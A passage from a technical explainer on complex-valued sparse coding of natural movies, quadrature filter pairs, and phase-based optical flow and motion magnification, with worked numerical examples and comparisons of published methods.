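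Starting with a positive amplitude does not always help. For the same input with an amplitude of 0.5 and a phase of 180°, Σ r P is −1.1, and one step of the same size changes the amplitude to −0.15 and the phase to about 168.5°. A negative amplitude is not allowed, and it would make the penalty λₛa negative, which lowers the energy. Setting the amplitude to zero leaves the element stuck, because its phase is still 115° from the correct one. A better repair is to reverse the amplitude's sign and add 180° to the phase, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The amplitude is then 0.15 at −11.5°, and the next step increases it. Cadieu and Olshausen's published update rules do not specify either repair.

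Small amplitudes cause a milder version of the problem. The phase gradient is proportional to the amplitude, and so is the distance the point (u, v) moves for a given change in phase. With the same residual along Q, the point therefore moves a hundred times more slowly at an amplitude of 0.05 than at 0.5. The phase is also unreliable when the amplitude is small. If u is 0.02 and v is 0, an error of 0.02 in v changes the phase by 45°. Olshausen and colleagues plot phases only where the amplitude is significant.

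The energy is also non-convex, so gradient descent can end in a solution that is not the best one. Polar coordinates cause part of the non-convexity, but the smoothness penalty causes some of it in any coordinates. Suppose a coefficient is at (1, 0) in the first frame. In the second frame, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both have an amplitude of 1 and no smoothness penalty, but their midpoint has an amplitude of zero and a penalty of λₜ. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. Learning the dictionary along with the coefficients adds further non-convexity, as it does in ordinary sparse coding. Cadieu and Olshausen ran their algorithm several times and got qualitatively similar results, which suggests that poor solutions were not a serious problem for the dictionary as a whole, though it doesn't show that the coefficients for each clip were the best possible.

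### Using two real coordinates

The algorithm can avoid several of these difficulties by searching over u and v and calculating the amplitude and phase afterwards. For a model without a smoothness penalty on the coefficients, the updates are

Δu ∝ Σₓ r Aᴿ − λₛ u/√(u² + v²)

Δv ∝ Σₓ r Aᴵ − λₛ v/√(u² + v²)

Młynarski uses this form for short stretches of speech. The penalty pulls the point straight towards the origin with constant strength λₛ, and no starting phase is needed. With the dictionary fixed, this energy is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

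The penalty's gradient is still undefined at the origin, so plain gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across it and leave inactive elements with small coefficients instead of exact zeros. Soft thresholding u and v together solves this. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the squared error alone, then shortens the vector (u, v) by an amount proportional to λₛ, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that. *Learning Convolutional Sparse Coding on Complex Domain for Interferometric Phase Restoration* (2020) describes the same operation for complex coefficients.

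For the four-pixel patch, one gradient step of size 1 reaches the responses (0.6, 0.8) from any starting point, including the one at 180°. Thresholding then gives the exact answer, (0.48, 0.64). The polar search was still slightly short of it after ten steps. Real dictionaries have overlapping elements and need many iterations in either form, so the reduction in steps would be smaller.

The smoothness penalty fits into this scheme if the algorithm updates one frame at a time. For an orthonormal pair with a response vector of length L, the best direction is still that of the response, and the best amplitude given the two neighbouring frames is

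a(t) = [L − λₛ + 2λₜ (a(t−1) + a(t+1))] / (1 + 4λₜ)

or zero if this is negative. With λₛ = 0.2, λₜ = 0.5 and neighbouring amplitudes of 0.5, a response of 0.1 gives an amplitude of 0.3. Without the neighbours, the same response would be below the threshold and the element would be off. The penalty can thus carry a feature through a weak frame, although it also exaggerates the feature's strength there.

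Paiton and colleagues build whole-group thresholding into a network that runs continuously. Each group has an internal state that accumulates its filter responses. Once the length of this state exceeds the threshold, all the group's units become active and reduce the input to other units in proportion to their overlap. The state depends on what came before, which has an effect similar to a smoothness penalty, although the network has no explicit one. On video from a head-mounted camera at 90 frames per second, the network's group amplitudes were more stable than those of independent subspace analysis.

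### The released code and the cost of inference

Cadieu published Matlab code for the later, larger version of the model, which also learns patterns among the amplitudes. The code first estimates a whitening transform and learns the first-layer elements in the whitened coordinates. It then infers a large batch of first-layer coefficients and uses them to learn the second layer's phase components, then its amplitude components.

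The conference paper describes a slightly different order. Cadieu and Olshausen trained the first layer until it converged, began training the second layer on the first layer's phases, and then inferred both layers together while learning continued. The first-layer pictures changed little after they first converged, so it is reasonable to study the first layer separately.

The code has two main scripts. Cadieu recommends starting with run_8.m, which uses 8×8 patches, though these are too small to show much structure in the second layer. The other script, run_20.m, uses the 20×20 patches of the published experiments. An optional setting runs the computation on a graphics processor, which helps with patches larger than 16×16 and makes 32×32 practical. The package also has two general-purpose minimisation routines, minFunc and minimize, so users are not limited to the fixed-step descent of the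 hand-worked example.

Cadieu notes that the code is not highly optimised and invites faster methods of inference and learning. A dictionary of 400 pairs contains 800 pictures of 400 pixels each. For a single step on a single frame, building the reconstruction therefore takes 320,000 multiplications, and comparing the residual with every picture takes another 320,000, before any reduction from whitening.

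Iterative optimisation for each input remains a problem in newer work. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) describes it as the central bottleneck of sparse coding. Chuang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *A factorization model of V1 complex cells is selectively invariant*, also use a recurrent procedure to separate amplitude from phase. A sparse autoencoder avoids the iterations, but its encoder has to approximate the competition between overlapping elements that the iterations carry out.

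## What the model learns from movies, still images and sound

Cadieu and Olshausen trained 400 two-dimensional elements on nature films. The elements started at random values and became small striped patterns, much like the elements of ordinary sparse coding. Each had one position, one orientation and a limited band of spatial frequencies. The stripes in each element's two pictures ended up roughly a quarter of a cycle apart.

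### The learned pairs

At each pixel, the values Aᴿ(x) and Aᴵ(x) are themselves the coordinates of a point in a plane. Call its length m(x) and its angle α(x). The element's contribution to the patch is then

a cos φ Aᴿ(x) + a sin φ Aᴵ(x) = a m(x) cos(α(x) − φ)

In the learned elements, m(x) is a localised, roughly Gaussian bump, and α(x) rises smoothly in one direction. The formula therefore describes stripes perpendicular to that direction inside a fixed window, and increasing φ moves them across the window. If α rises by 30° per pixel, an edge that moves two pixels per frame makes φ advance by 60° per frame.

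Olshausen and colleagues describe the two pictures as a Hilbert pair, meaning that shifting every wave in one picture by a quarter cycle gives the other. They checked this by taking the Fourier transform of the complex picture Aᴿ + jAᴵ. For a perfect pair of plain waves, cos kx + j sin kx equals e^(jkx), which has power at frequency k and none at −k. A single real picture always has equal power at k and −k. The learned elements had one-sided spectra, although nothing in the objective requires this.

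A one-sided spectrum is a fairly lenient test, though. For two plain waves of equal strength whose phases differ by θ, the power at −k is (1 − sin θ)/(1 + sin θ) times the power at k. The table compares this ratio with how much the feature's contrast varies over a full turn of the phase at constant amplitude.

| Phase difference θ | Power at −k relative to k | Highest contrast relative to lowest |
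|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 1.00 |
| 75° | 1.7% | 1.30 |
| 60° | 7.2% | 1.73 |
| 45° | 17.2% | 2.41 |

A pair 15° away from quadrature has a spectrum that looks almost perfectly one-sided, but its contrast varies by 30%. Neither paper reports the distribution of phase differences, so some learned elements may trace noticeable ellipses.

Cadieu and Olshausen also marked where each element is strongest, both within the patch and in the plane of spatial frequencies. The elements cover both evenly, so when an edge leaves one element's window, a neighbouring element can represent it.

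### Amplitudes and phases over time

Olshausen and colleagues encoded a 96-frame clip to see how the coefficients behave. Few amplitudes were large at any moment, but the large ones tended to stay large for a while. The coordinates u and v rose and fell from frame to frame, while the phases changed linearly with time during motion.

The amplitudes had much more of their power at low temporal frequencies than u and v did, as one would expect from the formula u = a cos φ.

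However, the inference procedure penalises changes in amplitude and leaves u and v free to change, so the penalty itself produces some of the difference. Encoding the same clip with the same dictionary and no smoothness penalty would show how much, but Olshausen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Over a different sequence of 50 frames, the phases inferred by the first layer alone could be "rather erratic". They became much more regular when the second layer, which learns which phases change together, was also used to infer them.

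### Larger dictionaries stay Gabor-like

Ordinary sparse coding finds new kinds of element when the dictionary grows. Olshausen and colleagues trained nine large real-valued dictionaries on still images, each 2.5, 5 or 10 times overcomplete, with 10%, 5% or 1% of its elements active. In a small dictionary of 100 elements, most elements responded to a range of about 1.5 octaves in spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling) and about 40° in orientation. As the dictionaries became larger or sparser, the elements no longer formed a single cluster around these values. Some became much more selective for orientation, and others lost their preferred orientation.

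The finest blobs covered the whole patch evenly. The ridges did too, but they were more closely spaced near horizontal and vertical. Olshausen and colleagues think the ridges may encode edges and contours, and the blobs may encode corners, junctions and the ends of lines.

By contrast, complex dictionaries trained on movies contained only Gabor-like elements, with no blobs or ridges, even when they were four times overcomplete. Olshausen and colleagues suggest that this is because the more diverse elements may not generalise well to smooth descriptions of image sequences.

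That may be right, but the complex and real-valued dictionaries differed in several ways. The complex ones used movies instead of still images, pairs instead of single pictures, and a smoothness penalty. They were also at most four times overcomplete, while the real-valued dictionaries separated most clearly at ten times, with 1% of elements active. A larger or sparser complex dictionary might still have produced new kinds of element.

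Geometry could explain part of the result. A small blob can move horizontally and vertically, and a single phase can't represent both movements independently. Stripes and long ridges don't have this problem, because they look nearly the same when they move along their own length, so geometry doesn't explain why the ridges are missing.

### Pairs without motion

Olshausen and colleagues attribute the pairs to an objective that makes the amplitudes both sparse and smooth over time. The smoothness penalty favours such pairs, but later experiments produced similar pairs without it.

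Chuang and colleagues report that their 2025 model learns approximately quadrature pairs of Gabor-like filters "without motion cues". Młynarski had described much the same result in 2013, when complex-valued sparse coding with only a sparse prior on the amplitudes learned phase-invariant features from patches of natural images. That model is close to the original first layer without its time term.

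Independent subspace analysis also learns phase-invariant features from still images, as Fel and colleagues note.

The still-image experiment by Laparra and colleagues is probably weaker evidence than it seems. Each of their 16×16-pixel patches has 256 Fourier coefficients, of which four are real. The other 252 form mirror pairs, and one member of each pair determines the other. That leaves 126 independent complex coefficients, the same as the number of filters they learned. If they used one coefficient from each pair, every possible filter had a one-sided spectrum, with its real and imaginary parts in quadrature, before any learning took place. The localised Gabor shape would still be a real finding, because the input format doesn't impose it.

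Still images could plausibly be enough, because a large collection of patches contains similar edges at every position, including all the positions that a moving edge would pass through. The joint penalty is low when one plane represents all of these edges, whether they came from successive frames or from unrelated photographs.

Chuang and colleagues also found pairs whose phase represents transformations other than the usual local shift. So learning these pairs doesn't require motion either, although the conference abstract doesn't specify the transformations or how common they are. The inferred phases of different units depended on one another, which suggests that a later stage could learn further structure.

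Their units were phase-invariant but more selective than the standard model of complex cells. Competition between elements is a likely reason. Suppose a patch exactly matches element B at one phase, and element A has an overlap of 0.5 with it. In the standard model, which squares and adds the responses of two filters, A's unit responds at half the amplitude of B's. In sparse coding with λ = 0.2, B has an amplitude of 0.8 and leaves a fifth of the pattern unexplained. A's response to this remainder is only 0.1, below the threshold λ, so A stays off.

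### Slowness and sparseness

The two penalties on amplitude also favour differently shaped elements. *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning* (Lies, Häfner and Bethge, 2014) compared them on 11×11-pixel patches, using the same architecture with 60 pairs of filters and changing only the objective. In one version the squared length of each pair's response had to change as slowly as possible over time, and in the other it had to be sparse.

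Sparseness gave localised filters, while slowness gave waves that extended across the whole patch. On patches that shifted by up to two pixels per step, the two waves in each pair had nearly the same frequency and orientation and were about a quarter cycle apart. When Lies and colleagues made the shifts wrap around, so that whatever left one side of the patch came back on the other, slowness recovered the Fourier basis almost exactly. Each pair's response then had a constant length, because no part of the image was lost. Results on natural movies resembled those for shifted patches.

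The reason for the large waves is fairly general. A unit with a small window has to switch off when a moving feature leaves the window, and a slowness term penalises that change. Under the smoothness penalty in Cadieu and Olshausen's energy, an amplitude that climbs to 1 in four equal steps and falls back in four adds 0.5λₜ. If the climb and the fall take ten steps each, they add only 0.2λₜ. But a wave that covers the whole patch describes a single edge poorly, because the code needs many other waves to cancel it everywhere else, and the sparsity penalty discourages using so many.

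Lies and colleagues then combined the sparseness and slowness objectives in different proportions. When both did equally well, the filters achieved slightly more than 80% of the possible improvement on each objective and looked much like those optimized for sparseness alone. They conclude that sparseness largely determined the filter shapes in earlier studies that combined the two. Removing sparseness would have changed those filters drastically, far more than removing slowness.

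The same is probably true of Cadieu and Olshausen's elements, which have small Gaussian windows. This isn't certain because, unlike Cadieu and Olshausen, Lies and colleagues required all their filters to be orthonormal and used no reconstruction error. The balance between the objectives also depends on how each is measured.

Neither slowness nor sparseness is essential for learning quadrature pairs, since slowness alone produced them on shifted patches and sparseness produces them on still images. The pairs may come partly from the architecture, because both methods combine the outputs of two filters into one length. Lies and colleagues point out that this already builds in some invariance.

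Time can still affect which transformation a pair represents. When Lies and colleagues rotated circular patches instead of shifting them, slowness produced waves that ran around the centre, like the pinwheel described earlier. With square patches, some pairs had no clear structure, because rotation brings pixels into the corners that the algorithm can't predict. Patches that grew and shrank gave striped filters near the patch boundary, where scaling looks like movement inwards or outwards. Sparseness alone can't distinguish these cases by their motion, because the sparseness objective doesn't depend on the order of the frames. Shuffling them would destroy the signal that slowness uses.

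In Cadieu and Olshausen's model, the time term probably affects the coefficients more than the basic shape of the pairs. It keeps an amplitude steady when the evidence in one frame is weak, and it makes the code easier to follow over time. Yun and co-workers, who trained a related model on natural video, also consider why complex cells are useful as well as how they emerge. In their model, the population of complex cells represents objects in a form that persists over time, while separate units represent the motion, which helps with prediction.

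### Speech and priors on the dictionary

In the main experiments, Młynarski applied complex-valued sparse coding to short stretches of speech, and the results show that the same kind of model can fail to learn useful phases. A waveform that arrives slightly earlier or later is the sound counterpart of an edge moving across a patch. A phase-invariant pair would keep the same amplitude under a small delay, and its phase would represent the delay.

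Few of the learned pairs did this. The others captured different aspects of the data.

Harmonics, which are whole multiples of the same base frequency, can conflict with phase invariance. Suppose the first waveform in a pair is a 200 Hz cosine and the second is a 400 Hz cosine. As a two-dimensional element, the pair can describe sounds that contain both tones, but its phase represents the balance between them rather than a position in time. Its amplitude also changes when the sound is delayed. If the input is the 200 Hz cosine alone, a delay of 1.25 milliseconds, a quarter of its cycle, turns it into a sine. Neither waveform matches the sine, so the amplitude falls to zero.

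Młynarski then added priors that favour pairs whose own amplitude and phase change smoothly from one sample to the next. In the earlier formula, this means a smooth window m and a steady ramp in α, now along the sound's time axis. The elements learned from movies had both properties without these priors.

Młynarski imposed continuity on the dictionary elements, whereas Cadieu and Olshausen imposed it on the coefficients. Penalising changes in the coefficients between successive stretches of sound might favour phase-invariant pairs for sustained vowels, where the waveform repeats, but it would help less with sounds that start and stop abruptly.

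The difference between images and speech suggests that intuitions from images may not transfer to other signals. Grouping dictionary vectors in pairs guarantees an amplitude and a phase for any data, including a language model's activations, but the phase need not correspond to a meaningful change. Good reconstruction does not rule this problem out, because a dictionary can reproduce the data even if its phases are not meaningful. To find out what a learned phase represents, one has to vary it while holding the amplitude fixed and look at or listen to the result.

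## Estimating motion from phase

In most of the pairs learned from natural movies, phase represents where a feature is within its cycle, so the phase's rate of change gives the feature's speed. Computer vision researchers were measuring motion this way by 1990, using filters with a fixed design instead of learned ones.

### From the shift theorem to phase constancy

Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of plain waves. Along one row of pixels, each wave has the form a cos(kx − φ). Moving the image right by d pixels replaces x by x − d, and

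a cos(k(x − d) − φ) = a cos(kx − (φ + kd))

By the Fourier shift theorem, a shift of d pixels leaves every amplitude unchanged and advances the phase of a wave of wavelength λ by 360° × d/λ. A shift of 2 pixels advances an 8-pixel wave by 90° and a 16-pixel wave by 45°, so either wave is enough to recover the shift.

The theorem is about waves that cover the whole image, so it suits scenes in which everything moves together. Measuring different motions in different places requires filters with small windows, such as Gabor pairs, which give an amplitude and a phase at every pixel. The theorem holds only approximately for these filters because, as Fleet and Jepson point out in *Stability of Phase Information*, when an image moves behind a fixed window, part of the pattern leaves on one side and something new enters on the other.

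Local methods therefore assume phase constancy, which means that a moving feature keeps the same local phase as it travels. Let φ(x, y, t) be the phase of the filtered video, and follow a point that moves so that its phase stays at some value c:

φ(x(t), y(t), t) = c

Differentiating with respect to time gives

φₓ dx/dt + φᵧ dy/dt + φₜ = 0

where the subscripts denote derivatives. With v = (dx/dt, dy/dt) for the velocity, this is the phase constancy equation:

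φₜ + v·∇φ = 0

For example, if a grating with a wavelength of 8 pixels moves right at 1 pixel per frame, the phase at a fixed pixel advances by 45° per frame. Within a single frame, the phase falls by 45° per pixel from left to right, because shifting a filter one pixel right puts a crest one pixel further left in its window. The equation becomes 45° − 45° × v = 0, so v is 1. Some researchers measure phase in the opposite direction, which reverses both signs and gives the same velocity.

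Fleet and Weiss (2005), in *Optical Flow Estimation*, derive an equation of the same form for brightness, Iₜ + v·∇I = 0. (Optical flow is the field of velocities across an image.) The brightness equation can give a false velocity when contrast changes. Suppose the same grating stands still while its contrast drops by 10% in one frame. One pixel to the right of a crest, the brightness falls from 0.707 to 0.636 and the slope is −0.555 per pixel, so the equation gives a velocity of 0.13 pixels per frame to the left. One pixel to the left of the crest, it gives the same speed to the right. The phase does not change, so the phase equation correctly gives zero velocity.

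### The aperture problem

The phase constancy equation has two unknowns, the horizontal and vertical parts of v, so one filter cannot determine both. It gives only the speed along the phase gradient, at right angles to the stripes:

s = −φₜ / |∇φ|, in the direction n = ∇φ / |∇φ|

Through a small window, vertical stripes moving right at 1 pixel per frame look the same whether or not they are also moving up at 5 pixels per frame. This ambiguity is called the aperture problem. Fleet and Weiss note that it remains in a region of any size if the image varies in only one direction.

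Filters of other orientations supply the missing information. Each one restricts the velocity to a line, n·v = s, and two lines that are not parallel meet at a point. With more than two filters, measurement errors usually prevent the lines from meeting exactly. Least squares then chooses the velocity that minimises

Σᵢ (nᵢ·v − sᵢ)²

Suppose the true velocity is 2 pixels right and 1 pixel up per frame, and three filters have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The correct speeds are 2, 1 and 2, but the oblique filter gives 2.3. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

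1.36 vₓ + 0.48 vᵧ = 3.38

0.48 vₓ + 1.64 vᵧ = 2.84

and the solution is (2.09, 1.12). An error of 0.3 in one speed has become errors of 0.09 and 0.12 in the velocity.

The estimate is much less accurate when the directions are similar. With two filters only 10° apart, random errors in their speeds grow about eightfold along the stripes. A long straight edge causes this problem because it mainly excites filters near its own orientation.

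*A Phase-Based Approach to the Estimation of the Optical Flow Field* (Gautama and Van Hulle, 2002) uses 11 filter pairs at each location and minimises the sum of the distances to the lines instead of the sum of the squared distances. In the example with three filters, this gives exactly (2, 1) despite the faulty speed. It would not give (2, 1) if the faulty speed belonged to the horizontal filter, but with 11 pairs a single bad measurement usually matters less.

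### Phase wrapping and the half-wavelength limit

A phase of 225° is the same as a phase of −135°. A method that compares two frames has to choose between them, and the usual choice is the smaller rotation. For the 8-pixel grating this gives:

| True speed (pixels per frame) | True phase advance | Advance as read | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 45° | 1 |
| 3 | 135° | 135° | 3 |
| 4 | 180° | 180° or −180° | 4 or −4 |
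| 5 | 225° | −135° | −3 |
| 7 | 315° | −45° | −1 |
| 8 | 360° | 0° | 0 |

At 5 pixels per frame the grating appears to move 3 pixels backwards, and at 8 it appears to stand still. The measured speed is correct only if the movement between frames is less than half a wavelength. No method can do better from this grating alone, since moving it 5 pixels right or 3 pixels left produces the same frame.

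In practice the limit is slightly lower. Gautama and Van Hulle tested their method on moving noise patterns, and its accuracy collapsed above 3.5 pixels per frame. For their filters, which had a wavelength of 7.92 pixels, that speed corresponds to a phase advance of 159° per frame. A small phase error can reverse the apparent direction when the advance is this close to 180°.

The standard remedy is to work from coarse to fine. When the image moves 5 pixels, the phase of a filter with a wavelength of 32 pixels advances by only 56°, so its shift is unambiguous. Suppose this coarse filter gives a slightly wrong estimate of 4.6 pixels. The phase of the 8-pixel filter should then advance by about 207°. Its measured shift could be either −135° or 225°, and 225° is much closer to the prediction, so the refined estimate is 5 pixels. Many programs equivalently shift the image back by 4.6 pixels and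 measure the remaining 0.4 pixels.

The coarse estimate must be within half the fine filter's wavelength, here 4 pixels, of the true displacement, or the fine estimate will converge on the wrong cycle. Fleet and Weiss warn that poor coarse estimates carry over to finer scales. A small object moving quickly across a still background is especially difficult because the background can dominate the coarse filter's response.

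### Fleet and Jepson's method

The general use of phase for optical flow began with Fleet and Jepson (1990), in *Computation of component image velocity from local phase information*. Their filters extend over time as well as space, and each one responds best to a particular orientation, scale and speed. Each filter gives a complex response z at every pixel and frame, from which they calculate the phase derivatives without computing the phase itself:

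φₜ = Im(z* zₜ) / |z|²

Im is the imaginary part and zₜ is the rate of change of z over time. If z is 3 + 4j and zₜ is −2 + 1.5j, then z* zₜ is 12.5j and |z|² is 25, so the phase advances by 0.5 radians, or about 29°, per frame. The same formula with x or y in place of t gives the spatial derivatives. The jump in the angle from 359° to 0° causes no error because z varies smoothly there. The half-wavelength limit still applies, because it comes from the spacing of the frames.

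*Performance of Optical Flow Techniques* (Barron, Fleet and Beauchemin, 1994) describes the remaining steps. For each filter, the method converts the phase derivatives into a speed along the phase gradient. It discards unreliable speeds, collects the rest from neighbourhoods of 5×5 pixels, and uses least squares to fit a velocity that can vary linearly across the neighbourhood. If the gradient directions are too similar or the fit is poor, it gives no velocity for that location.

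### Why phase is more stable than amplitude

Motion in a real scene can change the scale of an image as well as shift it. The texture on a wall, for example, expands as a camera approaches. In their study of stability, Fleet and Jepson represented a change of scale by retuning the filter instead of resizing the image. They split the retuned filter's response into a part that the original response predicts and a residual, which comes from image structure that only the retuned filter responds to.

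For a Gabor filter, a change of scale doesn't change the phase of the predicted part, so only the residual can alter the phase. If the residual is a fifth as long as the predicted part, it changes the phase by at most 11.5° and the amplitude by at most 20%. Phase turns once per wavelength, so for an 8-pixel wave an error of 11.5° displaces the feature by about a quarter of a pixel. Amplitude has no such steady relationship with position, so a 20% change could correspond to a large displacement or none. Fleet and Jepson found that points of equal phase mostly stayed in place as the scale changed, while points of equal amplitude often drifted.

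Their formulas assume the image is random noise, but the predictions also closely matched measurements on rows of pixels from natural images. Phase seems to be even more stable near edges, where waves of many frequencies line up, so a slightly different band of frequencies gives almost the same phase.

A filter with a wider frequency band tolerates larger changes of scale, but its window is smaller, so phase varies linearly over a shorter distance.

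### Phase singularities

Phase is not stable at all at some points. In *Phase singularities in scale-space*, Jepson and Fleet (1991) traced the worst of this instability to places where a filter's response is exactly zero. Phase is undefined at those places, and near them it can change very quickly or run backwards.

Zeros can occur in strongly textured regions, because waves within one filter's band can cancel. Suppose an image contains an 8-pixel wave of strength 1 and a 10-pixel wave of strength 0.9, whose phases change by 45° and 36° per pixel. Where the two waves line up, the phase of the combined response changes by about 41° per pixel. Where they are half a cycle apart, the amplitude is only 0.1 and the phase changes by 126° per pixel. If the strengths are swapped, the phase at that same point changes by 45° per pixel in the opposite direction.

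These errors affect Gautama and Van Hulle's method directly because it divides the phase advance by the filter's tuned frequency instead of the measured spatial gradient. With a filter tuned midway between the two waves and a pattern moving at 1 pixel per frame, the method would give slightly more than 3 pixels per frame at the point of cancellation in the first case, and slightly more than 1 pixel per frame backwards in the second. Measuring the spatial gradient removes the errors for a pattern that only shifts, but a little noise or a slight change of scale brings them back.

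Fleet and Jepson detect these places from two symptoms, a phase gradient far from the filter's tuning and an amplitude that changes steeply compared with its size. Along one spatial dimension, with phase measured as above, they keep a point only if

√[(φₓ + k)² + (aₓ/a)²] ≤ τσ

where k is the filter's tuned frequency, σ is the width of its band and τ is a threshold, normally 1.25. For a filter one octave wide, σ is a third of k. In the example, the left side is 0.02σ or less where the waves line up and 6.3σ where they cancel with the 8-pixel wave stronger, so the test rejects only the second point.

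Pure noise can pass this test, because it also produces waves within the filter's band. Fleet and Jepson therefore also require a minimum amplitude. They advise against relying on amplitude alone, because a threshold high enough to remove every singularity would also remove many low-amplitude points where the phase is stable.

Gautama and Van Hulle use filters that cover space only, so they can follow the phase at one location from frame to frame. They fit a straight line to the phase over five frames and reject the point if the errors are large compared with the slope. This test also catches many wrapping errors, because incorrectly wrapped phases rarely lie on a straight line.

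### Accuracy, occlusion and noise

Barron and colleagues compared nine optical flow methods on artificial videos with known velocities. They treated each velocity as a direction in space and time and measured the angle between the estimated and true directions. At a speed of 1 pixel per frame, a 10% error corresponds to about 2.5°. The table compares Fleet and Jepson's method with that of Lucas and Kanade, which applies least squares to the brightness equation. The percentages are the shares of pixels for which each method produced a velocity.

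| Video | Phase (Fleet and Jepson) | Brightness (Lucas and Kanade) |
|---|---|---|
| Textured surface, camera moving sideways | 0.23° at 49.7% | 0.66° at 39.8% |
| Textured surface, camera approaching | 0.80° at 46.5% | 1.94° at 48.2% |
| Flight through Yosemite valley | 5.28° at 30.6% | 4.28° at 35.1% |

On the textured surfaces, the phase method was more than twice as accurate as the brightness method. The Yosemite video has mountains that hide one another, drifting clouds and speeds of up to about 5 pixels per frame. It also has only 15 frames instead of the 21 the phase method normally uses, so Barron and colleagues had to shorten the filters and tune them to finer waves. Finer waves are more vulnerable to aliasing, the false patterns that appear when frames or pixels are too far apart. With the sky left out and a looser threshold for the phase method, the errors were 2.97° for phase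 and 2.80° for brightness.

Occlusion, where one surface hides another, breaks the assumption behind the phase constancy equation. Suppose a filter's window covers the boundary between a still surface and one that moves at 1 pixel per frame, and both contribute equally to an 8-pixel wave. If the two contributions start in phase, the combined phase advances by 22.5° per frame, which gives a speed of half a pixel per frame that neither surface has. After four frames the contributions are 180° apart and cancel, creating a singularity. The test for singularities can detect the cancellation, but it may accept the false speed before then. Fleet and Jepson do not expect the test to detect occlusion, and suggest also checking whether the matched regions look alike. Moving highlights on shiny surfaces cause similar problems.

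As in the learned code, noise disturbs the phase most where the amplitude is small. For an 8-pixel wave, noise of 0.05 at right angles to the response shifts the apparent position by 0.06 pixels at an amplitude of 1 and by 0.6 pixels at an amplitude of 0.1. When Gautama and Van Hulle added increasing noise to the video of the approaching surface, the average error stayed fairly constant because their method rejected more and more of the image, giving no estimates where the noise was too strong.

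### Motion magnification and frame interpolation

Phase can also be used to change the motion in a video, which requires filters that can rebuild the image from their outputs. The complex steerable pyramid, which Eero Simoncelli and co-workers introduced in the 1990s, is a popular choice. It splits an image into bands by scale and orientation and represents each band with complex coefficients. Applying the filters again and adding up the bands, plus what remains at the finest and coarsest scales, recovers the image.

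Wadhwa, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Phase-Based Video Motion Processing* (2013), used this pyramid to make invisible movements visible, such as a crane swaying in the wind. They tracked each coefficient's phase over time and kept only the changes at the rate of interest. They then multiplied these changes by a factor α, added the result to the original phase and rebuilt each frame. By the shift theorem, this turns a movement of δ pixels into one of (1 + α)δ pixels. For example, a sway of 0.05 pixels shifts the phase of a wave with a 16-pixel wavelength by 1.1°. With α = 50, the shift becomes 57°, or 2.55 pixels.

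The method never computes a velocity, so it does not have to solve the aperture problem, and tiny movements are far below the half-wavelength limit. But magnification is also limited, because changing the phase moves the stripes without moving the window around them. Wadhwa and colleagues estimate that the added movement αδ should stay below a quarter of a wavelength for filters one octave wide. In the example αδ is 2.5 pixels, which is acceptable for the 16-pixel wave but not for a 4-pixel wave, so fine details would blur or break up first. Filters half an octave wide have larger windows and raise the limit to half a wavelength. The representation then has 33 times as many numbers as the image instead of 12, partly because Wadhwa and colleagues also doubled the number of orientations.

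Earlier software magnified changes in brightness directly, which also amplified the noise. Changing phases instead moves the noise around without making it stronger. This assumes that the noise is much weaker than the signal, since otherwise the measured phase changes are mostly noise. Wadhwa and colleagues optionally average neighbouring phases, giving more weight to those with larger amplitudes.

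Frame interpolation creates new frames between existing ones, for example to slow a video down. In 2015, Simone Meyer and co-workers proposed doing this with phase. If a coefficient has a phase of 350° in one frame and 10° in the next, the shorter rotation is 20°, and the frame halfway between them should have a phase of 0°. Wrapping can swap light and dark in the new frame. For the 8-pixel grating moving at 5 pixels per frame, the correct halfway phase is 112.5° ahead of the first frame, but halving the wrapped shift of −135° gives −67.5°, which is 180° away from the correct phase.

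### Phase and learned optical flow

In *Making a Case for Learning Motion Representations with Phase*, Pintea and van Gemert (2016) proposed giving neural networks phase instead of optical flow. Optical flow follows points as they move, and can lose them when they leave the frame or pass behind something. Phase describes changes at fixed locations, so every frame has the same number of measurements. They proposed a network for recognising actions in which one part receives colour frames and another receives phases at several scales and orientations. They also suggested using phase to predict motion from a still image and to transfer motion from one video to another.

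They did not compare phase with optical flow experimentally, and their small demonstration of motion transfer used no learning. The design also leaves out amplitude, on the grounds that only phase corresponds to motion. Fleet and Jepson's results suggest this is a mistake, because amplitude helps show which phases are reliable.

*Neural Phase Correlation* (Reynolds, 2026) notes that networks trained to match images now dominate the field. It also reports that a network with learned filter pairs aligned heart scans about as accurately as the best published alternatives. This shows that phase can still be competitive inside a trained network, but medical alignment is a different task from optical flow in ordinary video, and recent direct comparisons on standard optical flow benchmarks appear to be rare. Learned optical flow has a clear advantage in principle for large movements, since it can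 compare distinctive features over long distances without the ambiguity of a repeating wave. Phase is probably most useful for movements much smaller than a wavelength, where phase cannot wrap and accuracy to a small fraction of a pixel matters.

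## Learning which phases change together

Fleet and Jepson's method uses a formula derived in advance to compute velocity from the phase shifts of many filters. The second layer of Cadieu and Olshausen's model learns from movies which phase shifts tend to occur together. The first layer does not constrain the phases, but when a branch swings across a patch, all the elements that describe it change phase in the same frame, and those with fine stripes change faster than those with coarse ones.

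### Phase shifts as a sparse sum

Write φ̇ᵢ(t) for the phase shift of element i, which is φᵢ(t) − φᵢ(t−1). Cadieu and Olshausen model it as

φ̇ᵢ(t) = Σₘ Dᵢₘ wₘ(t) + νᵢ(t)

Each column of D is a component, a list of 400 weights that gives the relative phase shift of each two-dimensional element. The coefficient wₘ(t) sets how strongly component m acts in frame t, and reversing its sign reverses the motion. The last term, νᵢ, is noise. The equation has the same form as ordinary sparse coding, but it models phase shifts instead of pixels and uses 100 components instead of pictures.

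The energy of the second layer is

E₂ = −κ Σᵢ,ₜ cos(φ̇ᵢ(t) − [Dw(t)]ᵢ) + β Σₘ,ₜ log(1 + (wₘ(t)/σ)²)

where [Dw]ᵢ is the phase shift that the active components predict for element i. The first sum leaves out elements with zero amplitude, because they have no defined phase. The second sum is the sparsity penalty. It rises steeply near w = σ and then flattens, so one large coefficient costs less than several medium ones. With β = σ = 1, a single coefficient of 4 costs 2.8, and four coefficients of 1 cost the same 2.8, but four of 2 cost 6.4 and a single 8 costs only 4.2.

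No term links w in one frame to w in the next, so a component can switch on for one frame and off again without extra penalty.

### Why the error is a cosine

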